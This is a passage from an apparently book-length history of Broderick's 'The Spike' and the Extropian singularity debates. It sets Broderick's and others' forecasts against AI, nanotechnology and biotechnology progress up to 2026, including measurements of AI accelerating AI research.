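Hanson's other objection was to the idea of runaway self-improvement. Some people, he wrote, picture an engineer working to make itself 1 percent smarter, with each step taking less time than the last. They assume that the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets better at it, but people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and later years of study add less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but Moore's law kept to its old pace because the design work had become harder too. This last example matters most for Broderick, who expected machines that help design better machines to shorten the doubling time.

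During the open debate, Hanson raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's scenario in which human-equivalent computers take over chip research and double their speed in two years, then one year, then six months, and so on to infinity. Hanson doubted that twice as many people in computer research would halve the doubling time, and saw no reason why extra machines would. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the scenario only to illustrate positive feedback. He agreed that it was implausible as it stood, but thought the truth would be more dramatic, since his example left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought.

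Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted Vinge's milder wording about understanding but questioned his timing. He remarked that most thoughtful people would expect superhuman machines and a barely imaginable world at some point in the next billion years. Vinge expected the machines within decades and the transformation within a few years after that, and he supported this speed only by repeating his analogy between evolution, human thought and faster machines.

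Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up with the processors that do the thinking, which he thought fit the history poorly. Progress had accelerated for most of the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and in the last century computers had become enormously faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers might still make up too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter. Hanson replied that even if computers came to dominate, total thinking power would double perhaps every two years at existing rates, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

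Max More, who had helped to start the movement, was also a sceptic and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he noted, and they have not yet built anything smarter. He argued that a mind that merely thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even a true superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so its effects would be gradual.

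Vinge had more often met the opposite doubt, from people who questioned whether machines would reach human level but readily accepted the next step. In his answer to More, he therefore imagined a future in which human-level AI never arrives because of "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in hardware would produce only linear growth in results. He took this possibility seriously without asserting that it was true. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities for the list. He put a very rapid takeoff in finely distributed computer systems first, and a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software second.

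Alexander Chislenko, another transhumanist, distrusted trend lines. He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He recalled that people had been excited by population growth, then energy use, then expansion into space. The first two slowed down, and people moved on to computer memory and speed before the third could. He thought it natural to pay most attention to whatever is "just about to peak". Stine fits this pattern, because he extrapolated travel speeds in 1961, a few years before their rise stalled. Chislenko also doubted that raw computing power would be enough. He wrote that if researchers can model the mind of a small insect, they will get "a lot of very fast insects" from a million times more computing power.

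Vinge agreed that people have this habit, but said that computing deserves special attention because it is plausibly connected to superhuman intelligence. This distinguishes computing from Stine's curves, since a faster aircraft does not help anyone think. But it does not answer the objection about fast insects, because Vinge assumed that more computing would lead to more intelligence.

### Spike or swell

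Benford, a physicist as well as a novelist, wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. For example, a quantity x that starts at 1 and grows at the rate x² follows Walsh's curve, 1/(1 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 1. If some kind of friction subtracts a thousandth of x³ from that rate, x levels off at 1,000 instead. Vinge agreed with Benford that his own version of the singularity did not imply that anything became infinite, and told another commentator that the false suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity".

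Broderick could therefore get little support for a near-vertical curve from Vinge, the writer he relied on most. Vinge still thought a sudden rise likely, but he treated it as "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence. Broderick needed a separate argument for the curve, and the main one available was the rapid self-improvement that Hanson and More disputed. Vinge's claim about prediction had also become weaker. Broderick had written of a wall, but progress can become harder to understand and still leave people able to forecast a good deal.

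Broderick had already begun to relax the idea that the change would be steep. In May 1998 Clemmensen was using "spike" for his own scenario, in which one person or a few set off an almost instantaneous change. He used "swell" for Sandberg's, in which a large part of the research community takes part and the change lasts perhaps a decade. In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) protested that he had meant "spike" only as a memorable synonym for Vinge's "singularity". He did not expect the rupture to happen overnight or even within a year, and thought the key idea was a horizon beyond which people could not usefully speculate. Clemmensen apologized and offered to call his own version a "phase change". Sandberg pointed out that he and Clemmensen had been debating only speed and self-improvement, to which prediction horizons were irrelevant.

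The question came up again in February 2001, when More told the list that he expected a powerful swell instead of a sudden spike. In *That swell spike*, Broderick (2001) called the difference "a matter of perspective". He had thought of the spike metaphor while sketching curves of technology that stay fairly flat for thousands of years and leap upward in the last few hundred. On that scale, he wrote, the swell people are living through is already a spike. He was agnostic about an overnight transformation because he did not know how much the physical world would slow things down. He hoped that from the inside the Spike would feel like a swell people could surf.

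Broderick was right about the graph, but the point weakens his case. If something doubles every twenty years, a chart covering 10,000 years shows about 97 percent of the rise in the last hundred, which is the final 1 percent of the chart's width. A chart that ended a century earlier would look the same, because an exponential curve has the same shape wherever it is cut off. This kind of spike is always at the right-hand edge, as Broderick accepted in 1998 when he wrote that the Spike "will recede as we approach it". The curve therefore gives no grounds for saying that it will arrive before 2050. To give it a date, he needed either doubling times that keep shrinking or the arrival of superhuman minds.

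Yudkowsky later found a similar problem in the wider debate. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI, he divided singularity thinkers into three schools, concerned with accelerating change, a prediction horizon and an intelligence explosion. Broderick drew on all three. Yudkowsky wrote that the schools' core claims support one another, but that their strong claims "tend to contradict each other".

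### Awe and "wow"

In early 1998 an American editor turned the book down because he thought technology was moving so fast that it would probably be out of date before he could publish it. Sandberg joked that Broderick should be almost flattered, since the editor evidently believed him. When the revised edition came out in 2001, Broderick asked list members who liked it to post short reviews on booksellers' sites, and advised anyone who thought it "deplorable rubbish" to keep quiet. The advice was also a joke, but it is a reason not to read too much into the praise.

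Less prominent members left only brief reactions. In *what they're saying about THE SPIKE*, posted in April, Broderick (2001) passed on an anonymous Amazon review that called the book "Virtually Unreadable" and complained about coinages such as "minting". Mark Walker replied that he had read it in a couple of sittings, and Emlyn O'Regan said he had liked it more than that. Nobody surveyed the list, so there is no way to tell how many members agreed with them or had read the book.

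In June, after unfavourable reviews in *Analog* and *Asimov's*, several members defended nanotechnology. Klemencic (2001), in *The Spike reviewed in Analog*, looked up an article that the reviewer Tom Easton had cited against atomic-scale machines, and found that it was entirely about micromachines, which engineers make by other methods. Broderick suggested that members send the magazines polite and preferably amusing corrections. Clark (2001), in *"The Spike" Nanotechnology and Norman Spinrad*, told *Asimov's* that he had only to look at the tree in his backyard to see nanotechnology at work. A tree shows that quantum mechanics does not forbid molecular machinery, but it is poor evidence that the very different machines Drexler proposed would work.

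Easton had also quoted words that Broderick said he had never written. Broderick told the list that the only "wow" in the book came from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky protested that he had used the word once in his career, in the phrase "gosh-wow", to mock boring futures in which unaltered people enjoy unlimited resources. Broderick replied that he had understood this, and took the point to be that people who say "gosh-wow" have no idea how "WOW" the real thing would be.

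That did not satisfy Yudkowsky either. "It's not big wow versus little wow, it's awe versus wow", he wrote. He wanted to keep "wow" for things that are "really cool but fundamentally harmless", such as the latest in wireless computing. In his 1997 review he had also wanted Broderick to convey that a tidal wave was coming whether people liked it or not. But Broderick also had to hold the attention of readers who wanted to know about the clothes, while Yudkowsky was addressing people who already took the singularity seriously.

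## The 2001 edition's scenarios and dates, compared with events to 2026

Broderick wrote the original text in 1996, so many of its examples were out of date by the time the revised edition appeared. On 27 January 2001 he told the Extropian list that he had made the opening a bit more accessible to a general audience and updated as many of the technological examples as he could. The largest change, he wrote, was a long closing chapter that briefly summarizes various thinkers' views on how and when a singularity would occur, ending with Yudkowsky's.

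Reviewers outside the Extropian movement were friendly but not always convinced that Broderick had reached the general reader. *Publishers Weekly* thought the book might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience, but that its vocabulary might still be too specialized. It also said that scientific change had "spiked" over the past 500 years, which confuses the long run-up with the Spike itself. *Artbyte* magazine called the book "a convincing account", and Melbourne's *Herald Sun* called it "a crash course to a wonderful, frightening world". Macmillan chose both quotes to promote the book, so they are a poor guide to the press as a whole.

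### Four ways to miss the Spike and seven ways to reach it

Broderick presented a shorter version of the closing chapter, "Tearing Toward the Spike", at a futures conference in Perth in May 2000. He begins with four futures in which no Spike occurs. In the first, a catastrophe such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact prevents it. In the second, life changes slowly or hardly at all. In the third, AI reaches human level and stalls, perhaps because no path leads from a human-like mind to a better one. In the fourth, the environment declines so badly that technical progress also fails.

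He then describes seven paths that do lead to a Spike:

1. Computers reach human level and go on to redesign themselves.
2. Computers connected to the brain make people more intelligent.
3. Neuroscience and faster computers make uploading possible.
4. The Internet amplifies the intelligence of the people who use it, or wakes up by itself.
5. Nanotechnology produces machines that can assemble almost anything from atoms.
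6. Biotechnology lengthens life and eventually enhances human abilities.
7. Somebody sets out to build a seed AI, as Yudkowsky planned to do.

Most of the seven paths to a Spike depend on computers continuing to improve, so they could stall together. A halt in that progress would delay uploading and brain augmentation as well as AI. The first and last paths share a mechanism and differ mainly in whether anyone is aiming for a Spike.

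The seed AI path gave Broderick a reason to distrust other people's timetables. Kurzweil, for example, expected computers to pass for conscious minds by 2029, but his description of a world that had gone through something like a Spike was set in 2099. Broderick could not see why this would take another seventy years, since a program able to redesign itself, faster each time, might need only a few. The objection is a good one against Kurzweil, who also believed in accelerating progress, but weaker against anyone who thinks, like Hanson, that each redesign would be harder than the one before.

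Kurzweil later shortened the gap between machines that could pass as human and the singularity to about fifteen years. Fourmilab's review of his *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives his date for the first as about 2030, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives his date for the second as the mid-2040s.

### The forecasts and what happened

The table includes the forecasts in the Perth paper and Clemmensen's forecast, which comes from the book. Three of the forecasters worked mainly on hardware or manufacturing. Peter Cochrane led a futures team at British Telecom, and Ralph Merkle and Eric Drexler worked on nanotechnology.

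| Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clemmensen | Singularity before 1 May 2006 | Missed |
| Cochrane | Human-level machines as early as 2016 | Missed; that year's best-known success, AlphaGo, could only play Go |
| Kurzweil | A cheap computer with the brain's capacity by about 2019; machines accepted as conscious by 2029; people and machines merged by 2099 | First date missed; the others are still to come |
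| Moravec | Multipurpose robots by 2010; humanlike competence in cheap computers by about 2039 | First date missed; second still to come |
| Merkle | Machines that assemble goods from atoms by 2020 at the latest | Missed |
| Drexler | Molecular nanotechnology by about 2015 | Missed |
| Vinge | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years of 1993; surprise if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Thirty years ended in 2023 without it; the outer limit is still to come |
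| Yudkowsky | Perhaps 2010, with 2005 and 2020 as the outer limits | Missed |

Broderick is not a reliable source for Vinge's dates because he reports them inconsistently. In Perth he gave Vinge's date as around 2020, perhaps as early as 2014. Vinge's 1993 paper gives a 25-year range that includes both years but does not single out 2014.

Every forecast that has come due has failed, and the rest are not yet due. An older forecast failed in the same way. Fisher and Severini recall that the American historian Henry Adams worked from the doubling of coal output in 1904 and later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

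The misses differ in size, however. Kurzweil's hardware forecast failed by a wide margin. In 1999 he put the brain at about 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, while a $1,000 graphics card of 2019 managed roughly 10^13 to 10^14, depending on the precision of the arithmetic, which made it 200 to 2,000 times too slow. His forecast for conversation did much better, even though machines learned to talk convincingly before the cheap computer with the brain's power that was supposed to make this possible had arrived. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which a judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time.

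Broderick's own forecast was looser. He expected a visible run-up within ten or twenty years, and everything to be in question by 2030, or 2050 at the latest. Eckersley (2001), in *The end of the world (as we know it)*, reported the same two dates from the Perth talk. Little was visible by 2010. By 2020 specialists could point to AlphaGo, programs that predicted the shapes of proteins, and language models that wrote passable prose, but most people noticed only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. If these advances were the run-up he expected, it came slightly late.

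### AI progress to 2026

The best evidence on the first path comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. If that continued, horizons would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in a little under two years.

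The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error of up to that size, a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, that would change the date of any milestone by only four or five months.

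Broderick's argument depends on doubling times that keep shrinking, and there are some signs that progress has sped up. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. It reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, with the faster growth starting in April 2024. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. This first acceleration looks like a new S-curve taking over from an old one, and it could have happened without machines improving themselves.

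A later acceleration at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is closer to what Broderick had in mind. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes an investigation that her colleagues at METR conducted without her. They found that Anthropic's AI capabilities advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before. AI's own contribution to research was probably the main reason the faster pace lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), gives the uncertainty range for the speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times.

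Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the reasons for attributing the continued speed to AI.

Cotra works out how much help the researchers must be getting if the estimate is right. Capability depends on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and on algorithms, which determine how much a model gains from that calculation. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and algorithms normally supply half of all progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Improving algorithms requires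 both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output without more computers takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range for this step is about four to nine times.

She then allows for the easiest discoveries running out sooner when research goes faster, which brings her estimate to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve. The calculation therefore includes Hanson's old objection about diminishing returns. These have not prevented a faster pace, but AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain it. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would rule out further acceleration.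 However, the pace has doubled only once, which is limited evidence for predicting a second and third doubling.

The importance of algorithms also undermines the method behind many of the old dates. Kurzweil and Moravec asked when computers would match the brain and largely expected intelligence to follow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher confirmed that this total includes reinforcement learning.

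Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* reports that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. It halves roughly every four and a half months, much faster than the eighteen-month doubling in the usual version of Moore's law. Hardware still matters because researchers need it to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But most of the book's forecasters started from a graph of chip prices, which leaves out this faster decline in the compute needed.

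### Where was HAL?

In his account of the seed AI path, Broderick predicts that along the way people would see only AI that specialized in developing software, and never a talking computer like HAL in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reasoning is sensible enough, since a machine wouldn't need casual conversation to improve itself, and by the time it learned any it would have passed human level.

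Events happened in the opposite order. Companies trained language models on huge collections of ordinary writing, which made general conversation possible without a self-improving program. The public first used the models as conversational partners that could also write some code, and the models became strong programmers later.

The prediction was better about where progress would concentrate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so reinforcement learning works well. Models have made less progress in judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled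 people tested on coding and optimization tasks. Broderick's third No Spike case, in which AI stalls at human level in every area, has therefore not happened, but weak judgement could still slow AI progress because somebody has to decide which research is worth doing.

The seventh path did not go as planned either. Yudkowsky's institute never built a seed AI and turned to AI safety research. The systems that now speed up AI research belong to large companies, whose staff set the goals and run the experiments. This arrangement is closer to Clemmensen's combination of people and computers than to a lone program rewriting itself.

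### The other paths

Progress elsewhere has been much slower. Brain implants have let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, which restores lost abilities but does not make anyone more intelligent. Uploading is further off, and nobody has yet uploaded a person. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not record everything a neuron does.

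Molecular nanotechnology has the worst record of the seven. Chemists can make molecular motors and fold DNA into chosen shapes, but nobody has built the general-purpose assembler that Drexler and Merkle expected. The economist John Quiggin noticed in 2005 that the word's meaning had changed. Once computer chip features measured tens of nanometres, people could call ordinary electronics "nanotech", which hid the lack of progress on the original idea.

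Biotechnology has done better, partly thanks to AI. Broderick noted that biologists would need powerful computers to work out how proteins fold. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But no treatment has yet been shown to slow human ageing as a whole. The Internet, the fourth path, has not become a mind, but it supplied much of the text used to train language models, which belong to the first path.

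As for the No Spike cases, no catastrophe has intervened. Environmental decline has continued but has not stopped AI research. 2024 was the first calendar year about 1.5°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. Much of life outside computing still changes slowly.

### Feasible, but would anyone do it?

Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher and critic, objected that a society may not pursue everything that is technically feasible. The Moon landings and Concorde support his point. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, and Concorde stopped carrying passengers in 2003, although engineers could have continued both.

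Vinge's argument from competition is one answer to this. Fisher and Severini treat it as a claim about human society, separate from any claim about technology. They add that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to achieve it first. Vinge's argument fits AI better than Moon landings, since a company can sell a better model immediately. Broderick did not think the course of events was wholly fixed, since in 1998 he urged people to debate it while they could still steer it.

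Blackford's point now has practical importance. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, a direct competitor, published the company's own figures and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Vinge doubted that rivals would keep to such limits.

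Quiggin raises a different doubt, about whether cheap computing must transform the economy. He first made the argument about Kurzweil's book, writing as John Q in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) and *Singularity draft review* (2005). It depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, its price falls about a thousandfold in twenty years. With an elasticity of 1.2, spending on computing roughly quadruples over that time. With an elasticity of 0.8, it shrinks to a quarter, and computers do much the same jobs as before at almost no cost. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps computing's share of the economy steady, which is why Quiggin calls the result a knife-edge.

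In 2005 Quiggin judged the figure to be slightly above 1. He suggested that it might stay near there if most problems came to resemble weather forecasting, where each equal improvement multiplies the computing needed. Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint" rests on the same idea. Quiggin also pointed out that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, despite the progress in electronics. This counts against Broderick's view that technology as a whole is accelerating, but not against Vinge's narrower view, which requires only superhuman minds.

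Quiggin (2026) reposted the argument on 29 November, with a new introduction, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He accepts that superintelligent agents, if they arrive, would let AI grow fast enough to take over the economy. If AI instead radically transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leaves most others unchanged, investors will lose most of what they have put into giant data centres. He finds this outcome "a bit more plausible" at present, but adds that no one can tell for sure. Past demand for computing cannot settle which outcome will occur, because people then had to find the uses for each new machine themselves.
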